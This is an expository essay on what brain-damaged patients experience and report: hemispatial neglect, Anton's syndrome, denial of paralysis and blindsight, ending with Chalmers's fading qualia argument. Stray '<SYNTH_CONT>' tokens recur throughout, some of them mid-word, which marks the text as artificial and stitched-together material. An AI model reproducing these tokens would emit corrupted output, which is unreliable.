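There are two main accounts of neglect. The attention account is that the patient's brain still represents the left side, but the right side captures and holds attention. The representation account is that the damage has removed or degraded the left half of the brain's map of surrounding space.

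*Unconscious mental imagery* describes simple evidence for the attention account. A patient asked to cross out lines on a page crosses out only those on the right, but when asked to erase the lines, the patient eventually erases all of them. Crossed-out lines stay on the page and keep attracting attention, whereas erased lines disappear, which frees the patient to notice the next one. If the left half of the map were simply missing, erasing the lines on the right should not help the patient find those on the left.

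Experiments with cues support the same account. In 1984 Michael Posner and colleagues found that people with parietal damage were especially slow to respond to a target on the affected side if a cue had just drawn their attention to the good side. They seemed able to direct attention to the affected side but had trouble detaching it from the good side. Sally's ability to see the food when someone pointed it out also fits this account.

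But directing attention to the left does not always help. In *Break-Down of Perceptual Awareness in Unilateral Neglect*, Bisiach and Rusconi (1990) showed four patients pairs of drawings that differed only on the left and asked them to trace the outlines with a finger. In most cases the patients still found no difference, even though their finger had crossed the altered detail or followed its contour. Bisiach and Rusconi thought that existing theories could not easily explain this. A defender of the attention account could reply that the patients followed the lines without attending to what they depicted, but then "attention" means something close to awareness, which it was supposed to explain.

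Treatment with prisms also suggests that neglect is more than a tendency to look the wrong way. Patients wear glasses that shift their view to the right while they practise pointing at targets. After they take the glasses off, their reaching is biased to the left for a while, and some signs of neglect improve. *Prism adaptation does not change the rightward spatial preference bias* reports on 11 patients who judged which of two mirror-image faces, each smiling on one side only, looked happier. People with neglect tend to choose the face smiling on the right, and the treatment did not change this preference.

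### The cathedral square in Milan

The most famous evidence for the representation account comes from *Unilateral neglect of representational space* (1978), in which Bisiach and Luzzatti asked two people with left neglect to describe a familiar place from memory. I.G., an 86-year-old retired manager, and N.V., a 72-year-old lawyer, had both had strokes where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet. Both knew the Piazza del Duomo, the square in front of Milan's cathedral.

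According to Psychiatric Times, Bisiach and Luzzatti first told I.G. to imagine standing at the far end of the square, facing the cathedral. She described the cathedral and its steps in front of her, then the Royal Palace and four other features, all on her right. Next they told her to imagine standing in the doorway of the cathedral and looking out. She listed seven features, including streets, arcades and shops. These were also on her right, which was now the side of the square she had left out before.

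N.V.'s results were similar, but he mentioned a few things on his left. Bisiach and Luzzatti noted that he described the right side in a lively way and sometimes dwelt on it, but listed the items on the left in an "absent-minded, almost annoyed tone".

I.G.'s two descriptions together covered both sides of the square, so she still remembered both, but the viewpoint she imagined determined which side she could describe. A problem with her eyes could not explain the omissions, because she was imagining the square rather than looking at it. The damage must have affected something involved in both perceiving and imagining a place.

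It is less certain that the patients were inspecting a mental picture. John Marshall and Peter Halligan later pointed out that I.G. and N.V. mentioned some features that buildings would have hidden from where they were imagining themselves. The patients may have been consulting something more like a map, imagining a walk, or drawing on general knowledge of the city. But the features they reported changed with the viewpoint, which would not have happened if they were reciting a memorised list. Whatever they were using was organised by left and right relative to their imagined position.

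The experiment does not rule out the attention account either. If people can attend to parts of a mental image as they attend to parts of a scene, I.G. may have formed a complete image and been unable to shift her attention to its left side. She would have given the same descriptions if the left half had never formed.

Researchers later tested whether neglect in imagination and neglect in vision always occur together. Bartolomeo, D'Erme and Gainotti (1994), in *The relationship between visuospatial and representational neglect*, tested people with damage to either hemisphere and found imagery neglect only after damage on the right. Every patient who had it also had visual neglect, but visual neglect by itself was the most common pattern. They suggested that visible objects on the right attract attention strongly, while an imagined scene attracts it less. This would explain why neglect is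 more common in vision.

It cannot explain the opposite pattern, which Cecilia Guariglia and colleagues described in 1993 in a man who neglected the left side of imagined places but not of real ones. Many other patients have only visual neglect. This double dissociation suggests that the two kinds of neglect depend on partly separate systems. Psychiatric Times cites a brain-scan study that points to one possible difference: imagery neglect occurred only when the damage also included fibres that cross between the hemispheres.

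Imagery neglect can occur alone, but the available studies do not support a confident estimate of how often. *In search of the disappeared half of it* (2014) reviewed 35 years of research and found a huge variety of tests and few reliable group studies. Because the condition can affect some kinds of imagined space and spare others, a patient may pass one test and fail the next.

### The burning house

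In 1988 Marshall and Halligan tested whether information on the left could still affect the choices of a woman with left neglect. They showed her two drawings of a house, one above the other, that were identical except for flames coming from the left side of one. She said that the houses were the same. *The Effect of Stimulus Duration and Motor Response in Hemispatial Neglect* recounts that when they asked which she would prefer to live in, she consistently chose the one that was not on fire. Many readers concluded that she had unconsciously recognised the fire and understood that it was dangerous.

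Not all later patients chose the intact house. One of Bisiach and Rusconi's patients kept choosing the burning one, saying that it was more spacious on the side with the flames, which did widen the outline of the house. Manning and Kartsounis (1993) described a man who chose the intact house but said it was because it had an extra fireplace. They took such invented reasons as a sign of how much the patient had registered without being fully aware of it.

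Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2018), in *Different patterns of confabulation in left visuo-spatial neglect*, review these cases and add a stranger one, that of P.C., a 70-year-old businessman who had had a stroke in the right temporal and parietal lobes. Over five days they showed him the two houses 60 times, with the burning one on top in half the trials. He always said the houses were different, never mentioned flames and chose the burning house every time. He gave a reason 50 times, most often that the house had a pergola (18 times), grapes (11) or a little plant (8). When the examiner pointed at the flames and asked whether they could be fire, he said they could not, because fire goes up.

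P.C.'s choices were as consistent as those of the woman in 1988, but in the opposite direction. Information from the left was influencing him, but not the information that the house was on fire. He seems to have registered a shape sticking out from the wall and supplied a pleasant explanation for it. He tended to make things up, including many of his answers when Dalla Barba and colleagues asked him about events in his own life, so his reasons can't be taken as a straightforward description of what he saw. But he mentioned a pergola, grapes and a plant, which might all be found on the side of a house, and that would be an odd coincidence if he had seen nothing there.

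*Burning houses revisited* (Moore, Hobden and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest attempt to repeat the experiment. The researchers tested 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect, and specified their analysis in advance. They also added control pairs in which one picture had harmless shading on one side instead of fire. Someone who understood the fire unconsciously should avoid the burning picture more than the shaded one.

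Only one patient reliably preferred the intact pictures while saying the two were the same, and that patient did not have neglect. When Moore and colleagues relaxed their criteria, they found five more, one of whom showed signs of neglect. All six avoided the shaded pictures about as much as the burning ones. Moore and colleagues conclude that the preference is neither common in neglect nor specific to it, and may have nothing to do with what fire means. A preference for the plainer or more symmetrical drawing would produce the same choices.

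These results remove most of the support for the dramatic reading of the burning house, but patients may still process the meaning of things they fail to report. Priming experiments test this by briefly showing a word or number on the neglected side and measuring whether it speeds up the response to a related item that the patient can see. Block cites a 1993 study by Regina McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues in which words on the neglected side sped up responses as much as words on the good side. In another experiment, four patients sorted numbers as larger or smaller than a reference number, and they were faster when a number they had just neglected belonged in the same category. This is better evidence than a choice between houses because it depends on many timed responses and on a specific relation between the neglected item and the visible one.

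### Unseen faces: G.K. and C.W.

In extinction, a patient misses an item on the left only when another appears on the right. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mild form of neglect or a separate disorder that often accompanies it. Extinction allows better-controlled experiments on the neglected side because patients sometimes see and sometimes miss the same picture in the same place.

Researchers can compare trials in which the patient misses the left picture of a pair with trials that show only the right picture. The patient reports the same thing in both cases, so any difference in brain activity reflects the missed picture. If the patient sees the left picture on some two-sided trials and misses it on others, researchers can also compare those trials, where the pictures are the same and only the report differs.

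Rees, Wojciulik and colleagues used the first comparison in *Unconscious activation of visual cortex in the damaged right hemisphere* (2000). Their patient, G.K., had a small area of damage in the lower right parietal lobe. They showed him photographs of faces and houses on the left, the right or both sides, and he pressed buttons to indicate where he had seen something. They measured his brain activity with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen. When G.K. missed a picture on the left, it still activated the primary visual cortex and neighbouring areas on the right, in much the same places and with the same timing as a picture he saw. They also found weak signs of face-specific activity in the right fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain that contains a region specialised for faces, but only at a lenient statistical threshold.

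The team scanned G.K. again and published the results in 2002. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Evoked Potential Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious* (Driver, Vuilleumier and colleagues, 2001) describes two changes from the first study. The trials were three seconds apart instead of nine, which provided more data. G.K. had also recovered somewhat: he had missed every left-hand picture on two-sided trials in the first study, but now missed only 28% of them. The team could therefore directly compare the left-hand pictures he saw with those he missed.

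Rees, Wojciulik and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of conscious and unconscious vision in parietal extinction*, found that faces G.K. missed now produced a robust response in the right fusiform face area. When he did see the picture on the left, activity was greater in the visual areas along the underside of the damaged hemisphere and in the frontal and parietal lobes of the intact left hemisphere.

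In *Neural fate of seen and unseen faces in visuospatial neglect*, Vuilleumier, Sagiv and colleagues independently studied C.W., a 67-year-old man who had had a stroke in the right parietal lobe two years earlier. He had mild visual neglect but no neglect in mental imagery. On the critical trials, a simple drawing of a face appeared on the left and a meaningless shape on the right for a quarter of a second. C.W. pressed one button if he saw a face and another if he did not. In the scanner, he detected 85 of 100 faces that appeared alone on the left but missed 68% of those that appeared with a shape.

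The faces C.W. missed produced no significant brain activity at the usual statistical threshold. At a more lenient threshold, Vuilleumier and colleagues found activity in the right primary visual cortex and in the lower temporal lobe on both sides, just beside the fusiform areas that were active only when he saw the face. The scans of both G.K. and C.W. therefore indicate that the brain processes a missed face beyond the first stages of vision, but they differ on how far.

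When C.W. saw the face, his right primary visual cortex, left parietal lobe and the fusiform gyrus on both sides were more active than when he missed it. Activity in his visual areas was also more closely linked to activity in the left frontal lobe, and activity in the fusiform gyrus was more closely linked to activity in the left parietal lobe as well.

Vuilleumier and colleagues also recorded voltages from C.W.'s scalp, which show the timing of brain activity much more precisely than a scanner can. Healthy people show a negative voltage over the temporal lobe, called the N170, about 170 milliseconds after a face appears. C.W. showed it both for faces he saw and for faces he missed, with no reliable difference. About 20 milliseconds later, a positive voltage appeared over the middle of his head, but only when he saw the face. His eyes may have moved differently around that time, which could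 explain part of this later difference.

The recordings from G.K. were less clear. Driver and colleagues describe unpublished work in which two earlier signals, at roughly 100 and 150 milliseconds, seemed to be absent over his damaged hemisphere when he missed a picture. He had no N170 on that side even for single faces that he saw clearly, so its absence for missed faces can't be linked to his missing them. A third patient, whom Carlo Marzi and colleagues tested with small lights, also had weaker early signals on trials he missed. In these two patients, the brain responded less to the left-hand stimulus before it could have worked out what the stimulus was.

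The disadvantage may begin even before a stimulus appears. Urner and colleagues showed I.P.J. faces on both sides in 207 trials and examined his brain activity in the seconds before the faces appeared. Two visual areas, one in each hemisphere, were more active before trials in which he saw the left face.

Driver and Vuilleumier think that visual areas must interact with the parietal and frontal areas that control attention for a person to become aware of something. The extra parietal and frontal activity fits this idea, but it may instead reflect noticing a face and deciding to say yes, which come after the experience or alongside it. C.W. did this on some two-sided trials and not on others. The button press itself is unlikely to explain the extra activity, because he pressed a button on nearly all of these trials, whether or not he saw the face.

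### What is it like on the neglected side?

When C.W. pressed the button for no face, he may have had no experience of the face. Some patients' descriptions of neglect support this. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, they object to the word "neglect" and say that there simply is no left side of space. They do not complain of a dark or blurred region. Healthy people similarly have no visual experience of the space behind their heads, not even of blackness.

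If a patient who misses a face doesn't experience it, some process that experience requires should be missing. This fits the weaker activity in visual areas and the weaker links with the parietal and frontal lobes. This view also implies that Sally began to experience her food when someone pointed it out. It is consistent with the priming experiments because it allows the brain to process words unconsciously.

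Block suggests instead that activity in the visual areas may itself be the experience, with the parietal and frontal lobes only making it accessible. If so, C.W. experienced the face without knowing it. Block considers this possibility worth investigating, and compares it to suddenly noticing a noise and realising that it has been going on for some time. He admits that the feeling of having heard it all along may be a false memory.

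The simplest version of Block's proposal predicts that visual areas should respond equally to seen and missed faces. In 2001 he cited G.K.'s first scans as evidence that they do. But G.K. missed every left-hand picture on the two-sided trials of that study, so there was no way to compare responses to the same pair of pictures when the left one was seen and when it was missed. The second study made that comparison and found more activity in the visual areas of the damaged hemisphere when G.K. saw the left-hand picture. C.W.'s fusiform areas responded only to faces he saw. Block can reply that attention increases activity in visual areas after the experience has begun, or that patients experience missed faces less intensely. Each reply weakens the claim that the patient has a normal experience and merely cannot report it. It is also unclear whether any test could detect an experience that its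 owner cannot access.

Perhaps patients instead experience things on the left weakly and cannot tell where those things are. The parietal lobe helps to locate things, so damage there might leave an object visible but without a definite place. *Seeing without a Scene* (Rafal, 2024) describes Bálint's syndrome, which results from damage to both parietal lobes. Patients can recognise an object in front of them, but they see only one at a time, cannot say whether it is to the left or right and cannot reach for it accurately. They also misjudge which colours belong to which shapes. When Rafal showed one patient an opaque yellow water pitcher, she said that it looked like a pitcher of lemonade. If patients with damage on both sides still see objects but cannot locate them properly, damage on one side might have a similar effect on half of the scene.

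On this view, patients should sometimes report fragments of what is on the left or put them in the wrong place, and they do both. Some people with neglect copy a drawing and move details from its left side to the right. P.C. saw a plant where there were flames, and Bisiach and Rusconi's patient found the burning house roomier. This view also fits the influence of brain activity before the picture appears, because that activity could easily push a weak signal above or below the level at which a patient reports it.

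C.W.'s answers seem to count against the idea that he had weak experiences. Vuilleumier and colleagues told him not to guess and to withhold a response if he was unsure, but he did so on only 7 of 200 critical trials in the scanner. If he often had a faint impression, we might expect him to hesitate more. But the question was whether he had seen a face, and a man with a vague sense of something could honestly and confidently answer no. He also seems to have been cautious about saying yes. In the sessions with scalp recordings, he reported a face on only one of 120 trials that had shapes on both sides. Phillips, a philosopher who has debated the subject with Block, questions whether unconscious perception is as well established as most researchers believe. Caution of this kind is one reason for doubt, because what looks like unconscious perception may be conscious perception that falls short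 of the person's standard for saying yes.

One patient can give more than one kind of answer, as P.C. did. He always said the two houses were different, so he must have noticed something on the left. When the examiners showed him a whole banknote and one with its left part missing, he always said they were the same but chose the whole one. He probably experienced the houses inaccurately, but he may not have experienced the gap in the banknote at all.

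The scans of G.K. and C.W. are evidence against the idea that they experienced missed faces vividly but couldn't report them, because a missed face did not affect their visual areas the way a seen face did. But neither the scans nor a button with two options can distinguish a faint experience of a missed face from none at all. It would help to ask patients how clear their impression was on each trial, and to make them say where something had been even when they were unsure they had seen it.

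## When patients misjudge their own loss

People with neglect seldom complain that half of the world has gone. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between lacking a representation of something and representing it as absent, which helps to explain why. Someone who opens a cupboard and finds it bare represents the absence of food, but someone who has never heard of the cupboard has no representation of its contents and does not feel that anything is missing.

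Everyone has gaps in their vision that they don't normally notice. There are no light-sensitive cells where the optic nerve leaves the retina, so each eye has a blind spot large enough to hide an egg at arm's length. People who close one eye still don't see a hole. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, mentions the hypothesis that experience also has gaps in time because it consists of separate frames. If so, we would expect nobody to notice these gaps, since noticing one would require being conscious during it.

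A patient may have to infer a loss from its effects, such as bumping into furniture. Brain damage can also impair this inference, and the patient may then claim abilities or experiences they have lost. Conversely, someone with damaged vision may have faint or unfamiliar visual experiences but deny having any.

### Denial of blindness

Damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain can make a person blind even though the eyes are healthy. A few of these patients insist that they can see. Neurologists call this Anton's syndrome, after Gabriel Anton, who described people who did not notice that they were blind or deaf. EyeWiki's *Anton Syndrome* traces the first recorded case to ancient Rome, where Harpaste, a slave in the household of the philosopher Seneca, went blind without knowing it. According to Seneca, she kept asking to move, saying her rooms were too dark.

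Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe an 83-year-old woman with strokes in both occipital lobes. She walked into objects but denied that she had lost her sight, and she gave false descriptions of her surroundings. Neurologists call this confabulation when the patient does not intend to deceive.

The syndrome is rare. Abdul-Rahman, Sanker and Chaurasia (2024) found 72 cases in 64 studies. Doctors probably miss others, because the patient claims to see and the pupils may still react to light, a reflex that does not need the visual cortex. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* adds that the two sides may be damaged at different times. A new stroke on one side can cause blindness if an older stroke has already damaged the other.

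None of the proposed explanations has much direct evidence. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* mentions memory loss or confusion. A patient might repeatedly discover that she is blind and then forget. This may be true of some patients, but others think fairly clearly about other things. Another proposal is that the brain has a system that monitors whether visual information is arriving, and that this system has either failed or is intact but cut off from the visual areas. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours a disconnection, caused by damage to the white matter of the parietal lobe, but acknowledges that the cause is unknown.

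Perhaps some patients mistake mental images for sight. They would then have visual experiences, though not of what is in front of them. But vivid images alone do not produce denial. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have lost some or all of their sight, have elaborate hallucinations and still know that their sight is impaired. A patient with Anton's syndrome who has such images must also have lost some ability to judge where they come from. If she has no visual experiences, her mistake is more radical, because she is wrong about whether she is having any at all. Her descriptions of the room would be false either way, so we cannot tell from them which mistake she is making.

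### Denial of paralysis

Denial of paralysis is much more common, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, reviews studies in which from under 20% to over 50% of patients denied that one side of their body was paralysed. The figure depends on how researchers define denial and how soon after the stroke they ask. Many patients recover awareness within three months, and in one group the rate of denial fell from 44% to 20%.

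One explanation is that many patients have lost feeling in the limb as well as movement, so they cannot feel that it has stayed still. This must make the paralysis harder to discover, but many people with numb, paralysed arms know that they are paralysed. Neglect may also stop patients from looking at the arm. However, when Mervi Jehkonen and colleagues assessed 57 people with recent right-hemisphere strokes, two were aware of their neglect but not of the weakness on their left side, and ten others were aware of the weakness but not of the neglect. Two patients are a small sample, but they suggest that denial of paralysis does not always result from being unaware of neglect.

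Another explanation is that patients refuse to accept the truth because it is unbearable. This motive fits some patients' cheerfulness, but it cannot be the whole explanation. It does not explain why Jehkonen's ten patients accepted a paralysed arm but denied a less frightening problem. It is also hard to reconcile with an experiment that the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran published in 1995. He ran cold water into the left ear of a woman who denied her paralysis. The cold water stimulates the organs of balance and can temporarily relieve neglect. She then said that her arm was paralysed and had been for days, although the water had not made paralysis any less distressing. Several hours later she denied it again.

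According to the monitoring account, people normally know they have moved because the brain predicts an intended movement and compares the prediction with signals from the eyes and the limb. If the comparison fails, the patient may have only the prediction to go on. In 2008 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this with four patients who denied their paralysis and four who did not. They placed a realistic false hand where the patient's left hand would be, then either asked the patient to raise it or said that someone else would. The patients who denied their paralysis were more likely to say that a motionless hand had moved when they had intended to raise it than when they had been told someone else would. Poor eyesight or a general tendency to say yes should have affected both conditions equally.

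Francesca Garbarini and colleagues (2012) found further evidence that these patients still plan movements. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines become rounder. The same happened in patients who denied their paralysis, even though the left hand that was supposed to draw the circles did not move, but not in patients who knew they were paralysed. Someone who says "I moved it" may therefore be describing an experience of moving and be wrong only about whether the arm moved.

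Confabulation explains the excuses patients give for not moving a paralysed arm, such as that it is tired or that they do not feel like moving it. These excuses make sense only if the patient already believes the arm works, so confabulation cannot be the original cause of that belief. The most plausible account combines failed monitoring, missing feedback and poor reasoning about the evidence, whose relative importance varies between patients.

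Gainotti uses the comparison with neglect to argue that denial of paralysis is not a special disorder of the self. In five studies that assessed patients for awareness of both kinds of deficit, people were more often unaware of their neglect or visual loss than of their paralysis. In one, 12 of 36 patients were unaware of being paralysed, while 28 of 32 were unaware of a visual defect. Gainotti suggests that the right hemisphere works more automatically and less consciously than the left because it lacks most of the machinery of language. Dennett's distinction offers a simpler explanation. When a paralysed patient tries to lift a cup and fails, the failure contradicts her intention, but a patient with no representation of the left side has no expectation about it to be contradicted. Comparisons between the hemispheres are also biased, because damage on the left often destroys the language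 a patient would need to deny anything.

### Blindsight: seeing without knowing it?

Patients with blindsight may understate how much they still see. The best-studied of them, GY, was in a traffic accident at the age of eight and lost nearly all the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere, except for a small part that serves the centre of gaze. He says he has lost all the vision on his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts.

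Researchers test such patients by making them choose even when they say they see nothing. Researchers may ask whether a pattern moved up or down, or in which of two time intervals a spot appeared. Someone with no information would be right half the time. In some conditions GY identifies the direction of movement almost perfectly.

*A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* describes another case, a 34-year-old man called HU. He had to guess whether a spot of light was present in his blind area. He said that he never saw it, but he guessed correctly in 99% of 290 trials. The experimenters then presented spots either there or at a place where he had shown no such ability, and asked whether he had even the faintest idea that he could detect them. His answers matched the location in 61% of 300 trials, when guessing would have given 50%. He knew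 something about his own ability, but his judgments of it were much less accurate than his guesses about the spot.

The information probably reaches other visual areas by routes that bypass the primary visual cortex, though islands of surviving cortex may explain some cases. Phillips notes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that nobody has carefully mapped the damage in DB, another famous patient, because he has metal clips in his brain.

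Most researchers conclude that these patients see unconsciously. Phillips argues that they see consciously but badly, and are cautious about calling it seeing. He relies on signal detection theory, which treats each decision as a judgement about a noisy internal signal. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the average signals are with and without a stimulus, in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, measures how cautious the person is about saying yes. It is zero for someone with no bias and positive for someone cautious. If the noise follows a normal distribution, then

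proportion of stimuli to which the person says yes = Φ(d′/2 − c)

proportion of correct choices between two intervals = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Caution lowers the first proportion but leaves the second alone, because a person choosing between intervals can simply pick the one with the stronger signal. Suppose that d′ is 2 and c is 2. The person will say yes to only 16% of the stimuli but choose the correct interval 92% of the time. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion was in fact about 2 when he had to say yes or no, and close to 0 when he chose between intervals.

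One kind of vision can therefore produce a large gap between what patients report and what they can do. But we can't tell from the equations which signals the person experiences. A weak signal might produce a faint experience that GY declines to mention, or it might guide his choice without any experience.

### The reply to Phillips

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients have some experience of certain stimuli, but ask whether this experience explains what the patients can do. GY could not use a vague feeling that something has appeared to judge whether a line is horizontal or vertical.

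They rely most on a comparison between the two sides of GY's visual field. Navindra Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli on his good side until he did equally well on both. He reported awareness in 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so lower confidence doesn't explain the difference. But his bets on that side matched his accuracy less closely. He seems to have known that he usually answered correctly there, but not which answers were correct.

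Phillips replies that equal performance does not imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver who goes by a traffic light's position and another driver who goes by its colour can both tell when it means stop, but they see different things. GY may likewise reach the right answer from an odd, impoverished experience that he is reluctant to call visual. Michel and Lau object that after years of practice in these experiments, he should have learned to recognise such experiences if he has them.

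They also question whether every signal below the criterion is a faint experience. Nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is there, and people don't faintly experience an elephant each time. The brain may have a perceptual criterion that determines whether a signal becomes conscious, in addition to the one a person uses to decide what to say. Someone could then answer cautiously because the signal had not become conscious, and Phillips's equations would describe that person just as well.

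Two further experiments have not settled the matter. In the first, Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY was less sensitive to stationary patterns when he answered yes or no than his choices between intervals would predict, though the two measures agreed for moving patterns. Phillips suggests that GY's criterion for answering yes varies from trial to trial when the patterns are stationary, which would make him look less sensitive than he is. Michel and Lau argue that it would vary only for stationary patterns because he has no conscious experience of them to help him keep it steady.

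In the other experiment, Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the part of his blind field where a pattern had *not* appeared. At high contrast, he named the part where it had appeared 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him for that part (64%). They concluded that the information was unconscious, since he could not use it flexibly. But Phillips points out that GY may have picked the location with the stronger signal as usual, intending to switch only if he definitely saw something. If he was very cautious about deciding that he had seen something, he would hardly ever have switched.

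### Graded reports and eye movements

When patients can choose from more than two answers to describe their awareness, the case for complete unawareness often weakens. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR. They then used a graded scale of awareness and found that GR's accuracy depended on how clear her experience was. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites further work in which blindsight seems to disappear with such scales. But Michel and Lau point to a patient studied by Chiara Mazzi and colleagues who reported some awareness more than half the time and still performed at chance in four of five tasks. Patients who report some awareness may therefore not be aware of the feature being tested.

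In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) tested eight people with damage to the visual pathways in the brain. All eight reported experiences in the blind field at least occasionally, and four did so in more than 10% of trials. One compared these to the "static noise" of an old television. Another was "confident about color but not shape". A third sensed that something was there but could not say what or where it was.

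Kronemer and colleagues also measured changes in pupil size, blinking and tiny eye movements. All four people who often reported awareness showed these responses, as did one of the four who rarely reported it. That person had mentioned slight shadows and a red tint about a dozen times, and may have been aware more often than they reported. But the eyes can also react to things a person does not experience. Researchers interpret eye measures by comparing them with reports, so when the two conflict in a patient, they need some other reason to trust the eye measures.

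These eight people had varied injuries, and most lacked the remarkable accuracy of GY or HU. Still, "blind" is too simple a description of many people with damage to the primary visual cortex. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* (Beyh, Rasche and colleagues, 2023) discusses patients who have a crude but conscious experience of movement. George Riddoch first described such patients in 1917. For stationary, low-contrast patterns, GY's reported awareness falls so far short of his ability that some unconscious processing remains the more natural explanation. This processing may occur alongside faint experience, even within a single trial.

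### Blindsight in mice

In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026) tried to produce blindsight in mice. They trained the mice to run through a virtual scene towards striped targets. A mouse earned a reward for running right when targets appeared in the centre and on the right, and for running to the centre when only the central target appeared. Mice cannot describe what they see, so running to the centre served as a report that there was no target on the right.

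After Bhatla and colleagues removed the left primary visual cortex, 14 of 16 mice usually ran to the centre even when there was a target on the right. But 8 of those 14 did significantly better when the right-hand target appeared alone. In another task, mice that acted blind could still tell whether a target on the right was near or far. Bhatla and colleagues conclude that the mice had lost conscious vision on that side but could still use unconscious vision.

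The pattern also resembles extinction, since the mice did better when the right-hand target had no competitor. Bhatla and colleagues argue against this because animals with neglect favour their good side, and these mice did not. To test whether weak vision could explain the result, they dimmed the right-hand target for healthy mice until those mice ran to the centre. The healthy mice could not use the dim target even when it appeared alone, which is good evidence against a simple loss of brightness. It does not exclude every kind of degraded experience, and Bhatla and colleagues recommend further tests that use the same stimuli to measure both kinds of vision.

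Bhatla and colleagues' most surprising result concerns the hippocampus. Destroying the left hippocampus in mice had no effect on vision, and destroying the left visual cortex with a toxin that spared most of its partner area in the thalamus had little effect. When they destroyed both, most of the mice acted blind on the right, and some showed the blindsight pattern. Temporarily silencing the hippocampus in an otherwise intact brain also produced the blindsight pattern. The researchers infer that each area can compensate for the permanent loss of the other.

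This would be an example of redundancy that single lesions hide. It could explain why H.M. could still see after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus on both sides. It predicts that silencing a person's hippocampus on one side would briefly abolish conscious vision on the opposite side. Until someone tests that, we know only that the hippocampus affects which target a mouse runs to. The mouse's choice might depend on attention or very brief memory, and so might a person's verbal report.

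### What recovered patients remember

Some patients have recovered and described what the loss was like. The French physician Jacques Lordat lost his speech in 1825 and later lectured about it. He said he had been able to think through the meaning of a familiar prayer without finding a single word of it. This supports the view that thought and experience can continue without language, but Lordat was describing the episode years later, using language he had lacked at the time.

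After the effect of the cold water wore off, Ramachandran asked his patient what she had told him about her arms. She remembered the test but said she had told him that both arms were fine. If her doctors had relied on this memory, they would have missed the period when she knew she was paralysed.

Other patients change their minds permanently. In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues described a woman who stopped denying her paralysis as soon as she saw a video of herself. If a patient like her later says that deep down she knew all along, she might be right. She might also be combining what she has since learned with a vague memory of being uneasy, as someone who knows how a film ends may remember having guessed it.

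Because people can forget experiences, a missing memory is weaker evidence that there was no experience than a memory is that there was one. People under some sedatives can talk and complain of pain, then remember nothing the next day. Similarly, if researchers in a blindsight experiment wait until the end of a session to ask what a patient saw, the patient may have forgotten a faint sensation from an hour before. A recovered patient's account is most useful when someone can compare it with what the patient said and did at the time. A detail that nobody could have told the patient afterwards is stronger evidence than a general impression.

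### The fading qualia argument

These cases bear on a famous philosophical argument about whether people could be thoroughly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses it to defend the view that experience depends on how the parts of a system interact, and not on what they are made of. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The argument assumes the opposite view and tries to derive something incredible from it:

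1. Suppose that a silicon system could have exactly the same functional organisation as your brain and yet have no experience.
2. Replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do precisely the same job. You go on behaving as you would have done, and everything you say about your experience stays the same.
3. Since you begin with experience and end without it, experience must either vanish suddenly at some point or fade gradually.
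4. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could extinguish a rich experience, because no known law of nature has such abrupt breaks.
5. If experience fades, there is a stage at which you see pale pink and hear a distant rumble, while sincerely describing bright red shirts and a roaring crowd.
6. It is hard to believe that a rational person with nothing wrong with their thinking could be so mistaken.
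7. So experience probably does not fade, and the silicon system probably has it too.

Chalmers calls the person at the halfway stage Joe. He argues that fading is implausible in our world, but accepts that it is logically possible.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome. As doctors install the chips, you realise that you are going blind. They hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you see nothing, but you hear your own voice say that you see a red object. You still judge your own experience correctly, but you have lost control of what you say about it.

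Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain supports the victim's horror. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when he was contentedly watching a ball game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. A new belief or a desire to scream should make some difference to what happens inside the system. Locked-in syndrome differs from Searle's story because the patient's thoughts about being unable to speak or move are part of what the brain is doing.

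### Are patients who deny blindness irrational?

People with Anton's syndrome seem to be real cases like Chalmers's Joe. They are conscious and claim to see, but probably have little or no visual experience. Chalmers replies that these patients are not fully rational. He argues that the way they form beliefs is damaged, so they may believe anything, whereas Joe reasons as well as ever.

People can be unaware of one deficit while judging another correctly, so patients who misjudge a loss need not be irrational in general. The ten patients in Jehkonen's study who were unaware of their neglect knew that they were weak on one side, so they could still recognise and accept bad news about their bodies. Denial of blindness can also occur in people whose thinking is otherwise fairly well preserved. Someone who talks sensibly about most things can therefore still be wrong about a particular part of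 their experience.

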